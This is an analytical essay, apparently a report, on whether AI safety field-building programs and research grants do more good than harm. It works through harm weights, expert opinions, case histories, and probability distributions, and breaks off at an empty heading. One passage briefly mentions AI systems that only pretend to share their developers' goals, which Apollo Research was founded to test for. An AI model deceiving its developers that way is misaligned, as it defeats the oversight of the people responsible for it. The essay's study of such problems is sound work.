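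A program can be among someone's top four influences without having caused their career. One of the career histories that Coefficient Giving later collected goes from a reading group at Harvard to a retreat, then to MATS, then to a job at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. All three programs could claim credit for that career, and a funder who added up their claims would count it three times. A modeler who treated the 60% as the share of safety careers that the program caused would credit it with 12 of the 20 careers in the example instead of 8, raising its total from 40 to 60 safety-years.

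Randomly choosing among qualified applicants would give a much better answer, and Kidd has discussed trying this at MATS. But a trial with 100 fellows and 100 rejected applicants would be too small to measure harm well. If about 10% of each group went into capabilities work, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 percentage points, twice the 4-point effect assumed in the example. The same trial could easily detect a 32-point increase in safety careers. Kidd suggested looking at results after 6 to 18 months, which may also be too soon to tell where careers are going.

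### Outcomes too rare to appear in the records

Rare disasters are harder still to measure. If they occurred at a rate of one per thousand fellows, even a group as large as the 647 in the nine-program dataset would include no cases about half the time. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would require following about 3,000 alumni, more than four times as many as the dataset covers, and finding no cases.

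The researchers would also have to measure the right thing. A junior engineer and the founder of a leading AI company could both select "working on AI capabilities", and each would count as one person. The harm might occur years after the survey, and the person responsible might never have answered it.

Even if a thorough check of all 647 careers found no disasters, the true rate could be as high as about 0.46% at the 95% confidence level. If each disaster cancels 2,000 safety-years, as in the earlier invented example, the expected loss could be anywhere from zero to about 9 safety-years per fellow, compared with an expected gain of 1.6 from safety careers.

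## Expert judgments of harm, used as negative weights

A modeler who has counted the alumni in capabilities work still has to estimate how much harm each of them does. Nobody has measured that, so the modeler has to rely on the judgment of people who know the field.

The simplest way to use such a judgment is as a fixed harm weight, w, in the model. In the running example, the talent program is worth 40 − 5w safety-years and the direct research grants are worth 20 − 0.5w. At the break-even weight of about 4.4, both are worth 17.8 safety-years. The program's value falls to zero when w is 8, and the grants' value does so when w is 40.

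People who defend talent programs often ask how much capabilities work a program could cause before it did more harm than good. In the example, the program breaks even at a weight of 8, but a funder who could make grants instead should switch at 4.4. At a weight of 6, the program still produces a net 10 safety-years, but the grants produce 17.

### Weights from people who run programs

In 2023, MATS estimated that one more median MATS participant working on safety was worth having 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers, which implies a harm weight of 0.1 to 0.2 per capabilities researcher. MATS reasoned that most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety had more easy problems left to solve.

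The 2026 commenter who is probably Kidd has since lowered the weight, in a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). Asya Bergal, who makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote the essay. The commenter now thinks that one new median safety researcher offsets about 100 new median capabilities researchers (a weight of 0.01), though 10 (a weight of 0.1) "isn't crazy". The commenter did not explain the change.

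The comments on *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, an essay by an organizer of university AI safety groups, contain two older estimates of w. One participant was unsure but guessed that field-building would still be beneficial if it produced more than ten median capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, which implies a w below 0.1. Another suggested that a program breaks even if it leaves the overall ratio of capabilities to safety researchers unchanged, and estimated that ratio at about 20 to 1, which gives a weight of 0.05.

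All of these weights are far too low to change the ranking. At a weight of 0.1, the program leads 39.5 to 19.95. Even at 0.2, the harm subtracts only one safety-year from the program's total.

The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them run talent programs or spend time with people who do, and they may have picked up the numbers from each other. They know the participants well, but they have a reason to hope the harm is small. None of them described a method that someone else could repeat.

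### Answers from anonymous experts

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, compiled by Benjamin Hilton in 2023, offers a wider range of opinion. 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people, whom it knew to disagree, whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. Eleven replied. None gave a harm weight, but some of their answers limit what it could be.

Expert 9 wrote that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has "double the amount of impact", because the choice speeds up safety research and also leaves more time for it. Taken literally, this means a year of capabilities work does as much harm as a year of safety work does good, so w is 1. The program would then win 35 to 19.5. The expert was probably making a general point rather than giving a measurement, but no other answer implies a higher weight.

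Expert 3 was much more pessimistic, saying that capabilities work hastens the destruction of everything and that this effect completely dominates the benefits of having a concerned person inside an AI company, such as learning about current systems and influencing colleagues. But the harm could be far greater than those benefits without being greater than the value of a year of safety research. The answer therefore implies that w is positive, but not that it is above 4.4.

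Expert 10 agreed that speeding up capabilities is bad, all else equal, but thought that one engineer usually makes little difference and can easily do enough good to make up for it. Expert 8 tried to estimate that difference from the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. One more person would increase that group by 1/6,000. Expert 8 expected the benefits to be much larger, since a person who knows the wider field might bring new ideas to safety research or help to set norms at an AI company.

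These views allow for a negative w, which would mean that a year of capabilities work by a safety-minded person does more good than harm. Expert 11 thought that capabilities work at a large AI company was probably net positive if the person helped the leading companies to trust one another and the public to trust them. This condition is demanding. Expert 11's example of a significant contribution was a 1% reduction in one major company's estimate of the chance that another would betray it. Expert 11 thought that someone who couldn't judge whether they were having that kind of effect should stay out of capabilities research altogether.

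In his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd gave another reason to doubt that capabilities work is always harmful. He argued that more capable models had made some safety research possible, including the first interesting experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge their answers. He was "50-50" on whether reinforcement learning from human feedback had sped up capabilities unnecessarily, partly because he thought someone else would soon have developed it.

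A negative weight would help the program more than the grants because the program produces more capabilities-years. At a weight of −0.5, the program would score 42.5 and the grants 20.25.

The experts' answers may not apply to the fellow in the example who goes into capabilities. The harm weight describes a median capabilities researcher, while 80,000 Hours asked about people who want to reduce AI risk. She probably started with that aim but may not keep it. Expert 4 warned that people who join AI companies to learn useful skills can gradually come to think the risk is overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Expert 1 had noticed that people at these companies tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected that this was partly due to motivated reasoning and pressure to conform. A modeler who uses a negative weight for her five years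 assumes that she keeps her original aims throughout.

### If safety work also backfires

All of these weights depend on the assumption that a safety-year has positive value. A commenter on Bergal's essay questioned this. Methods that keep current AI systems under control may fail on much more powerful ones. If these methods also help companies build those systems sooner, research on these methods could do mostly harm. The commenter no longer accepts the most extreme version of this argument, but knows people who do.

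Suppose that half of all safety work backfires and does as much harm as the other half does good. The program's 40 safety-years and the grants' 20 both net to zero, leaving −5w for the program and −0.5w for the grants. The grants score higher at any positive weight, although a funder would do better to pay for neither. If 60% backfires, the program's safety careers do 8 safety-years of net harm and the grants do 4, so producing many researchers counts against the program.

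A funder can apply a different percentage to each option. Grants pay for specified work, so the funder can choose projects that seem less likely to backfire, but it has much less control over what fellows will work on four years later.

### The neglectedness argument

Many of the low weights depend on the idea that an additional person makes more difference in safety than in capabilities because safety is more neglected. The earlier example used this reasoning. It started with an illustrative 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and adding 500 to each improved the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. From the same starting numbers, a program that added 500 safety researchers could also add 5,000 capabilities researchers without making the ratio worse.

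The ratio of safety to capabilities researchers matters if safety researchers have to finish a certain amount of work before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose it will arrive after another 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work. With 10,000 capabilities researchers, this takes ten years, during which 1,000 safety researchers do 10,000 researcher-years of work. With 500 more people in each group, it takes about nine and a half years, but the 1,500 safety researchers do nearly 14,300 researcher-years of work. Dangerous AI arrives almost six months sooner, but the world is better prepared for it.

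The same model gives a harm weight of 0.1, which is the number of safety researchers divided by the number of capabilities researchers. One more capabilities researcher shortens the time available by about 1/10,000, so each of the 1,000 safety researchers loses that fraction of their remaining work. Together they lose about a tenth of what one of them would have done.

A weight calculated this way depends on the size of each field. If the number of safety researchers doubled to 2,000 while the number of capabilities researchers stayed the same, the weight would rise to 0.2, so successful field-building weakens the argument for more of it. The weight also depends on who counts as a capabilities researcher. With 1,000 safety researchers, if only 2,000 of the 10,000 capabilities researchers do work that brings dangerous AI closer, the weight for each of them is 0.5.

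The argument can fail if safety also needs calendar time. Governments need time to pass laws and negotiate treaties, and some research must be done one step at a time, however many people are available. Expert 3 gave the example of a problem that would take 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study and 10 years with it. Faster progress in capabilities would leave fewer years to work on such a problem. In the model above, a necessary treaty that takes 9.8 years to negotiate would be ready in time with the original 10,000 capabilities researchers but too late with 10,500, and the additional safety research would not make up for the missing treaty.

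Expert 1 indicated that their advice would probably change if advancing capabilities by a month did much more harm than advancing alignment research by a month did good. If the harm and good were equal, 10,000 people working on capabilities for a month would do as much harm as 1,000 people working on alignment did good, so w would be 0.1. For w to reach the break-even weight of 4.4, a month of capabilities progress would have to do about 44 times as much harm as a month of alignment progress does good.

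Either of two beliefs could support this seemingly extreme view. One is that time is very valuable, because governments and companies are badly prepared and will use any delay well. The other is that current safety research achieves little. Another commenter below Bergal's essay thinks that most current alignment work is useless, like most work in any field, and that people in AI safety do more good by helping others understand the situation. Because the harm weight is measured in safety-years, it rises when a safety-year is worth less, even if capabilities work is no more harmful than before.

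Someone else in the discussion doubted that field-building still speeds up AI development much. They expected the effect to be much smaller than in the past because so much money and interest now flows into AI from people with no concern for catastrophic risk. This is a good reason for a lower weight on the median recruit, whom an AI company could easily replace. It applies less well to someone with rare skills. It also doesn't help estimate the value of time, and even a small delay could matter if time is valuable enough.

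### What changes when AI systems do research

These calculations also assume that human researchers will remain useful for years. A commenter on Bergal's essay estimated that perhaps half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at research. The commenter expects AI to outperform top experts by 2028 and would already put less effort into recruiting beginners.

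If half of the eight counterfactual safety careers contributed nothing for this reason, the program would produce 20 safety-years, the same as the grants. The capabilities career would be equally likely to contribute nothing, so the program's expected capabilities-years would fall to 2.5, still more than the grants' 0.5. Any positive harm weight would therefore favor the grants.

A shorter useful career has a similar effect. With no harm counted, each new career must be worth at least 2.5 discounted years for the program to match the grants. At a weight of 1, that rises to about 2.8. The grants are less exposed to this problem because they pay for immediate work by people who already know how to do it.

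Others in the discussion were less worried. One replied that safety research accounts for very little of the good that people in AI safety do, and that AI tools would help newcomers catch up. Another had often seen people, including some university students, do useful work less than a year after getting involved. A third conceded that the problem was much smaller for policy and communications, but expected that AI agents would soon replace people without some minimum knowledge of AI safety, even in managing other AI agents. How soon people can contribute probably differs between fellowships and introductory courses, since a fellow with research experience can contribute immediately, while a first-year student may need several years.

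Automation could also change the harm weight. If AI tools multiply every researcher's output in a field by the same factor, the weight from the neglectedness argument stays at 0.1, because each person still contributes the same share of the field's work. But if AI systems work mostly on their own, they add to the number of researchers. If they do the work of 90,000 people in capabilities and 1,000 in safety, the totals become 100,000 and 2,000, and the weight falls to 0.02. One more person then matters less in both fields, but especially in capabilities. This would be one way to justify the commenter's move from 0.1 toward 0.01, though a funder who accepted it would also have to lower their estimate of the safety-years each new career produces.

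### How the break-even weight changes

The break-even weight of 4.4 is well above any weight the experts suggested, but it is sensitive to the other inputs. The table shows the break-even weight when one input changes at a time and the grants stay at 20 − 0.5w.

| Change to the example | Value of the program | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 − 5w | 4.4 |
| Graduates' 40 years of safety research have the grants' spillover of 0.05 capabilities-years per researcher-year | 40 − 7w | 3.1 |
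| 6 counterfactual safety careers instead of 8 | 30 − 5w | 2.2 |
| Each career is worth 3 years instead of 5 | 24 − 3w | 1.6 |
| 5 counterfactual safety careers instead of 8 | 25 − 5w | 1.1 |
| Even split between safety and capabilities | 22.5 − 22.5w | 0.11 |
| Each career is worth 2.5 years instead of 5 | 20 − 2.5w | 0 |

Only the last two changes bring the break-even weight down to the range that people in field-building have suggested. With an even split, the program comes out narrowly ahead at a weight of 0.1 (20.25 to 19.95) but falls behind at 0.2 (18 to 19.9). The alumni records for MATS do not show a split nearly that bad. Such a split is more plausible for programs whose graduates struggle to find safety jobs, and people in the comments on *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* knew of some who had gone into capabilities for that reason.

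If a funder believes the weight is 0.2 or less, the harm changes the gap between the two options by less than one safety-year, while one counterfactual safety career more or less changes it by five. This funder would learn more from a better estimate of how many careers the program changes than from a better estimate of the weight. If a funder thinks the weight is between 1 and 10, the choice depends on both the number of careers and the weight.

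### What a single weight leaves out

The experts distinguished sharply between capabilities jobs, but a single weight treats all capabilities work as equally harmful. Expert 6 was most concerned about published work that makes it cheaper to train large models with a broad understanding of the world, and told students not to worry because most of their projects don't end up mattering. Expert 1 thought a junior technical job at an AI company probably did more good through the skills it taught than harm through the work itself. The same expert expected senior jobs in fundraising or publicity to be harmful unless the person strongly supported the company's approach to safety. Expert 5 mainly considered whether the company published its advances.

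These differences make the median a poor guide. Suppose that the average harm weight is 0.1, but that 1% of capabilities researchers make all the progress. The weight is then 10 for each of them and 0 for everyone else, including the median researcher. If the example's one capabilities career is in that 1%, the program does 10 safety-years of net harm. MATS selects people for technical ability, so its alumni are more likely than most to end up in influential jobs. Its safety researchers may also be unusually influential, and could be worth much more than one safety-year per year.

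A single weight also leaves out uncertainty about its value. A funder might be 90% sure that w is 0.1 but see a 10% chance that it is 50. The average is about 5.1, so the grants have the higher expected value, even though the program is very probably the better choice. Using the most likely weight would favor the program instead.

Some harms do not depend on how many people go into capabilities, so a weight on capabilities-years leaves them out. Bergal mentions field-builders who misrepresent important ideas, alienate potential allies, or give influence to people who make the field worse. She thinks the good has substantially outweighed such harms so far.

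The harm weight can include rare disasters, but only awkwardly. In the earlier hypothetical case, one fellow in a thousand does damage equal to 2,000 safety-years, so the expected loss for a group of 25 is 50 safety-years. Spreading that loss over the program's 5 capabilities-years would add 10 to the harm weight. The program's total would be correct, but the model would imply that halving the number of ordinary capabilities careers also halves the risk of disaster. It would also subtract 5 safety-years from the grants' total for their 0.5 capabilities-years, whether or not they carry any such risk.

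## Case histories of very large effects

The disaster that cancels 2,000 safety-years is hypothetical, but people in AI safety can name real companies, people and research projects that they think caused very large harm. They can also name a few very large successes. Alumni records cover too few people to contain many such cases, so individual histories are the main evidence about them.

### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

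A commenter on Bergal's essay made the broadest accusation, writing that three leading AI companies (DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) exist, loosely speaking, because of early efforts to build up work on existential risk. The commenter thought that field-building has probably done far more harm than good so far if those companies count, but wasn't sure that they should.

The companies' links to the field differ. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, wrote in an online discussion that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were concerned about safety and then decided to found DeepMind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who became their first funder. They might well have found another investor without the introduction.

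In 2017, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) granted $30 million to OpenAI, which had been founded two years earlier. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several of them had worked on safety. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety work, led Anthropic's first funding round.

None of the three companies grew out of a fellowship like MATS. Their histories are evidence that the field's ideas, contacts and money can reach people who go on to start AI companies. This is a different risk from a fellow taking an engineering job at one.

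Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, objects to counting only the companies. He thinks anyone who traces the harms of field-building that far must trace its benefits equally far. The movement has a public record of worrying about these problems early and for altruistic reasons, and it is one of the few places people turn to when working out what to do about AI. Habryka thinks this may outweigh the harm from speeding up AI, but he also finds it plausible that the movement's overall effect is strongly negative.

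Bergal is more confident. She thinks the world would be worse off without the wider movement, and she doubts that the companies sped up AI enough for the world to lose much useful preparation time. She expects that people would be facing the risks more blindly without the movement.

The acceleration needed to cancel the benefits of field-building depends on how many researchers it adds. Suppose that dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in 20 years, and that field-building doubles the number of safety researchers from 500 to 1,000. Without field-building, the 500 researchers would do 10,000 researcher-years of work before dangerous AI arrived. With it, the 1,000 researchers would do as much in 10 years, so the companies would have to bring the date forward by 10 years to cancel the gain. If field-building raised the number only from 900 to 1,000, two years would be enough. These numbers are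 invented, and the calculation, like the neglectedness argument, ignores anything that needs calendar time.

The two sides disagree about what would have happened without the movement, as well as about how to count its effects. To settle this, they would need to know how many safety researchers there would have been and when other people would have built similar companies, and nobody can observe either.

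The total effect of past work is also a poor guide to the effect of the next grant. The founding of OpenAI matters to a funder choosing between a fellowship and a research project today only if either could have a similar effect, and Bergal expects any further acceleration to be much smaller.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022 after using its customers' money to cover losses at his trading firm. A US jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

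Sam Bankman-Fried was linked to field-building through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and that supplied many early AI safety recruits. William MacAskill, one of its founders, met Bankman-Fried when Bankman-Fried was a student and encouraged him to earn a lot of money and give it away. In 2022, FTX's philanthropic fund committed more than $100 million to causes that included AI safety. FTX also invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

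Hardly anyone defends the fraud, but people disagree about whether to count it as a harm of AI safety field-building. A funder who does has to explain why the donations don't also count as a benefit. If the funder leaves the fraud out, they have to explain why a movement should be credited with its successful recruits without being held responsible for the others.

The models discussed so far would leave out the harm. In the running example, the physics graduate counts for zero if she takes the bank job. Bankman-Fried studied physics and started his career at a trading firm, and these models would have subtracted nothing for the harm he later caused, whatever weight they put on capabilities-years.

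Bergal cites his actions as an example of the substantial negatives in the record but still concludes that the record is very positive overall. She calls this her personal best guess, based on a general assessment of the groups working on catastrophic risks, and she believes that a number of her colleagues at Coefficient Giving share her enthusiasm for field-building. She and her colleagues know the field unusually well, but they also chose many of the grants they are judging. Bergal's essay does not itemize the harms or estimate their size.

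### Mechanize

Mechanize is a recent enough case to test the idea that the large harms all lie in the past. Three researchers from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, started Mechanize in April 2025 to build simulated workplaces where AI agents can practice. One of the three, Besiroglu, had co-founded Epoch. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) gave their goal as "the full automation of the economy" and wanted to reach it as soon as possible.

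Mechanize began with software. According to Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up*, each of its training environments consists of a prompt, a working codebase and a grader that checks what the agent did. In August 2026, Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion to hire some of the company's roughly 35 people and license its technology. Google has since completed the deal, and Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile shows him at Google DeepMind since August, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying Business Insider's reporting.

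Open Philanthropy's link to Mechanize is indirect. It was a major funder of Epoch, and one critic accused Mechanize's founders of effectively using that money to develop a startup idea. Another person asked for evidence that Open Philanthropy had funded Mechanize, and the reply cited only Epoch's funding. Epoch is a research group, so the case counts against research grants at least as much as against talent programs.

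Here both sides agree on the direction of the effect, since the founders set out to make AI more capable, but they disagree about whether that is bad. Barnett and colleagues expect automation to bring "vast abundance" and much higher standards of living. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, told Besiroglu he was a traitor to the cause of keeping the world safe from powerful AI.

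The size of the effect is harder to judge. Thirty-five people working for the 16 months between the company's launch and the talks would be about 47 capabilities-years, which would cancel fewer than 5 safety-years at a harm weight of 0.1. But Google was prepared to pay over $40 million per employee, which suggests that these were not median capabilities researchers. The price doesn't measure how much Mechanize sped up AI, because some of it was for the technology and other companies might have built similar environments anyway. Still, it makes a weight based on the median researcher look far too low for this group.

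### Whether harm is predictable

Habryka doubts that the bad cases are just bad luck. He thinks some kinds of capacity-building, the term he and Bergal use for field-building, are predictably very good and others predictably very bad. By his short test, the bad kind mostly moves people into places that reward them for building more powerful AI systems or gaining power themselves, while the good kind puts people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, with some concern for accuracy.

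If he is right, a funder should assign a much higher chance of causing disaster to a fellowship that places most of its graduates at AI companies than to one that trains policy researchers, even if both report the same number of safety careers.

The test fits Bankman-Fried, who had set out to become rich, better than it fits Mechanize. Epoch published data and forecasts that help people understand AI, which is closer to the work that counts as good under the test, yet three of its researchers left to found Mechanize and automate the economy. Habryka allows for such exceptions. He says his predictions hold for whole classes of work and that many individual organizations will have effects of the opposite sign. He also admits that the test is only a rough summary of his judgment, so other people can't easily apply it, but he offered to register predictions that others could check later.

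Bergal and Habryka would disagree about some of Bergal's examples of success. One is a former director of Harvard's AI safety student group who now works on alignment at OpenAI. Bergal presents this career as high-impact, but a program that produced many careers like it could look harmful under Habryka's test, because OpenAI rewards people for building more powerful systems.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

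Grants can also cause large-scale harm. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano helped develop at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He was an employee, not a grantee, but grants support this kind of alignment research.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) still thinks the work on RLHF was worthwhile. He argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution and seen how it fails. He adds that more ambitious methods, such as debate between AI systems, also need a way to learn from expensive human feedback. He also thinks other people would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important.

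He estimates that the harm was small. He makes a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in that period, though not among the top 10. He thinks it brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Habryka argued that RLHF had a very large effect on capabilities through ChatGPT. OpenAI had released GPT-3 well before ChatGPT, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between them. He estimated that ChatGPT did as much for capabilities as $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up RLHF by then. Habryka took this as evidence that other labs would not have done it soon.

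Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a chat assistant that was easy for anyone to use, released when few people had noticed how good language models had become. He had seen only modest differences between an OpenAI model tuned without RLHF and a later one tuned with it. Other commenters noted that OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so even those differences may not be due to RLHF alone.

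Habryka also based an argument on the early Bing chatbot. Microsoft appeared to have trained it without RLHF, though this was a guess, and it behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. Someone else blamed poor training data, since older models without RLHF did not have the same faults.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that, and guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at advanced AI and gave some weight to the possibility of a much worse race.

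If research time is what matters, these guesses convert roughly into safety-years. With 1,000 safety researchers, each lost week equals about 19 safety-years.

| Estimate | Time lost | Safety-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, his own work on RLHF and early language models | a few days (3 used here) | 8 |
| Christiano, the ChatGPT release | 1–4 weeks | 19–77 |
| Habryka, RLHF's share of ChatGPT at one half | 4–8 weeks | 77–154 |
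| Habryka, the ChatGPT release | 8–16 weeks | 154–308 |

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so the third row is his lower estimate. In the running example, a million dollars of direct research grants produces 20 safety-years. By Habryka's figures, RLHF therefore cancelled the output of at least $4 million to $8 million of grants. By Christiano's figures for his own work, the loss was equivalent to less than half a million dollars of grants. These estimates exclude any benefits, which Christiano believes were larger than the losses.

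Another critic tried to judge the work without weighing its benefits against its harms. The critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the alignment researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano rejected both claims, replying that most research has an effect by making something happen earlier, and that a harmful side effect doesn't show the total effect is negative until someone has compared it with the benefits.

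People disagree even about the effect of ChatGPT's fame. Christiano thinks drawing the world's attention to AI a week earlier may have been good, and that the lost time interrupted little because little work on AI risk was under way in 2018. One commenter expected a frightened public to support regulation. Habryka instead expected regulation to become harder once companies as large as Google and Microsoft were racing.

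RLHF should worry anyone who funds research, but it may be an unusual case. In the discussion with the Long-Term Future Fund manager, another participant said that nearly all of the field's worst contributions to capabilities came from people in the community who went to work on capabilities directly and found some justification for it, and almost none came from safety research with unintended effects. The manager mostly agreed and gave RLHF as the strongest candidate for an exception. If they are right, very large harms are more of a problem for talent programs, which change what people do with their careers, than for grants. But this is two people's impression, and Mechanize shows that people can also leave an organization supported by research funding to work on capabilities.

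### Large successes

Marius Hobbhahn is one of the clearest successes. Someone gave him a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, and he later studied machine learning so he could work on safety. In 2022, a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for research he did on the side. He joined MATS in early 2023 and decided that the biggest problem was AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals. Nobody was building tests for this, so he founded Apollo Research to build them.

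One founder can be worth many ordinary careers. If an organization employs 20 people for five years, and none of them would otherwise have worked on safety, it produces 100 safety-years, compared with 5 for an ordinary counterfactual safety career in the running example. Apollo's true figure is unknown, and some of its staff would surely have worked on safety elsewhere. Hobbhahn's case doesn't favor either side of the comparison, because his work can be credited to both the program and the grant.

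Ryan Kidd's career can be attributed more clearly to talent programs. He took part in the MATS pilot after two other organizations had turned him down. During the program, he sent one of the organizers a document about how to improve it, was invited to join the team, and was a co-leader by late 2022. Hundreds of people have since gone through MATS, and his impact depends on theirs. He is one of the program's best results if it does good, but he has added to the harm if it is harmful on balance.

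Bergal collected these histories from people she thinks are doing high-impact work, so the collection could not include failures. Critics choose failures instead, and both lists leave out people with unremarkable careers.

In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter is some evidence against the claim that everyone who joins these companies stops worrying about risk, and it gives some support to the experts who thought a concerned employee could influence colleagues. But the number of signatures doesn't show whether the letter changed what the companies did, or whether many of the signatories worked there because of field-building, and both would have to be true for the letter to justify a lower harm weight.

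### No list of the worst grants

The cases are good evidence that a single person or project can do far more good or harm than a typical one, but they can't show how often this happens. If the critics are right about five harmful cases, that is one for every 200 of the roughly 1,000 people who work in the field full time, or one for every 1,400 of the 7,000 people who have taken BlueDot's courses. Neither comparison really fits, since Hassabis never took a course and Christiano was not a grantee.

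Funders are in the best position to improve estimates of harm because they know what they paid for. But the Long-Term Future Fund manager admitted that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants very well, though it was working on this. The fund couldn't name its ten worst grants, let alone estimate the damage they did. The manager had raised concerns about some grants before the fund made them, but recalled that these concerns were mostly about how applicants treated other people or about their professional integrity, and possibly never about AI capabilities.

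The manager deserves credit for saying so. Bergal's essay has no such list for Coefficient Giving either. Without one, a funder who says its grants have done more good than harm is comparing successes it has collected with failures it happens to remember. It would be better to draw a random sample of old grants and trace what became of each, including those nobody talks about. The Long-Term Future Fund publishes a database of its grants, so an outsider could draw the sample but would still need the fund's help to learn what went wrong.

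## Probability distributions over the sign and size of impact

Nobody knows how often field-building produces an organization like Mechanize or Apollo Research, but a model can include such cases without predicting which fellow or grant will produce them. To do this, it uses a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every value an input or outcome might take. The funder then compares the options by expected value.

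### An uncertain harm weight

The harm weight, w, is the simplest input to treat this way. In the running example, the talent program is worth 40 − 5w safety-years and the direct research grants are worth 20 − 0.5w. Both values are linear in w, so their expected values depend only on the mean of w. The grants have the higher expected value if that mean is above the break-even weight of 4.4. A funder who is certain that w is 3 and a funder who thinks it could be anything from 0 to 100, with a mean of 3, should both choose the program.

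The experts' guesses about w differ by factors of ten. That suits a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of w follows a bell curve. Take a median of 0.1, which several people in field-building have suggested, and a 90% chance that w lies between 0.01 and 1, a range that covers every positive weight the experts gave. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the top of the range gives the standard deviation, σ, and σ gives the mean:

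σ = ln(1 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 1.645 = 1.40

mean = 0.1 × exp(σ² ÷ 2) = 0.1 × 2.66 = 0.27

The mean is higher than the median because a value ten times the median raises the average far more than a value a tenth of the median lowers it. At a mean of 0.27, the program's result is higher, at 38.7 compared with 19.9.

Now suppose the funder is less certain, with a 90% interval from 0.001 to 10 and the same median of 0.1. σ doubles to 2.80, but the mean rises nineteenfold, to 0.1 × exp(3.92), or 5.0, and the grants now rank above the program, 17.5 to 14.8. The added uncertainty is enough to reverse the ranking, even though the funder has no new reason to think capabilities work is harmful. There is still a 91% chance that w is below 4.4, in which case the program is the better choice.

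Very high values of w cause the reversal. In a lognormal, values more than z standard deviations above the median on the log scale contribute a share Φ(σ − z) of the mean, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The top 2.5% of values start at z = 1.96, so they contribute Φ(0.84), or about 80%, of the mean.

The top 2.5% of values begin at a w of about 24. If the funder caps them at 24, they contribute 0.025 × 24, or 0.6, to the mean. The lower 97.5% still contribute a fifth of the old mean, or 1.0. The new mean is therefore 1.6, and the program comes out ahead again, 31.9 to 19.2.

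Whether the cap is legitimate depends on the reason for it. The wide distribution gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that w is above 570, which would mean that one median capabilities researcher cancels more than half of what the thousand or so people in AI safety do in the same year. A funder who doesn't find that credible should cut off the tail, because the distribution doesn't describe their beliefs. A funder who finds it possible but would rather ignore it is changing the decision rule rather than the estimate. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, also discounts extreme results in its simulations.

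A distribution that spreads the logarithm of w evenly can have the same median of 0.1 and the same 90% interval of 0.001 to 10, but its maximum is about 17 and its mean is only 1.6. Two modelers could therefore agree on the median and the interval and still recommend different options, so stating the range more carefully doesn't solve the problem.

Modelers often estimate a mean by averaging random draws. With the wide lognormal, the average of 10,000 draws has a standard error of about 2.5, which is half the mean, so the program could look better than the grants in one run and worse in the next. Calculating the mean from a formula is safer where one exists.

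### Letting the weight fall below zero

A lognormal rules out negative weights, but some of the experts thought a safety-minded person in a capabilities job could do more good than harm. A mixture allows for this by drawing w from one distribution with some probability and from another the rest of the time. Suppose w has a 75% chance of coming from the wide lognormal and a 25% chance of being −0.5. The mean is then 0.75 × 5.04 − 0.25 × 0.5, or 3.65, and the program comes out ahead, 21.7 to 18.2.

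Most of that change occurs because the mixture makes the extreme values a quarter less likely, which helps the program. The benefits of capabilities work contribute little. If the 25% were at zero instead of −0.5, the mean would be 3.8 and the program would still win.

Benefits could also be as large as the harms. If there is a 10% chance that w is the negative of a draw from the same lognormal, the mean of w is 0.9 × 5.04 − 0.1 × 5.04, or about 4.0, which is just low enough for the program.

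| Distribution of w | Mean | Program | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, 90% interval 0.01 to 1 | 0.27 | 38.7 | 19.9 |
| Lognormal, 90% interval 0.001 to 10 | 5.0 | 14.8 | 17.5 |
| Wide lognormal with a cap at 24 | 1.6 | 31.9 | 19.2 |
| Even spread of the logarithm, 90% interval 0.001 to 10 | 1.6 | 31.9 | 19.2 |
| 75% wide lognormal, 25% at −0.5 | 3.65 | 21.7 | 18.2 |
| 90% wide lognormal, 10% its negative | 4.0 | 19.9 | 18.0 |

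### When the mean of w misleads

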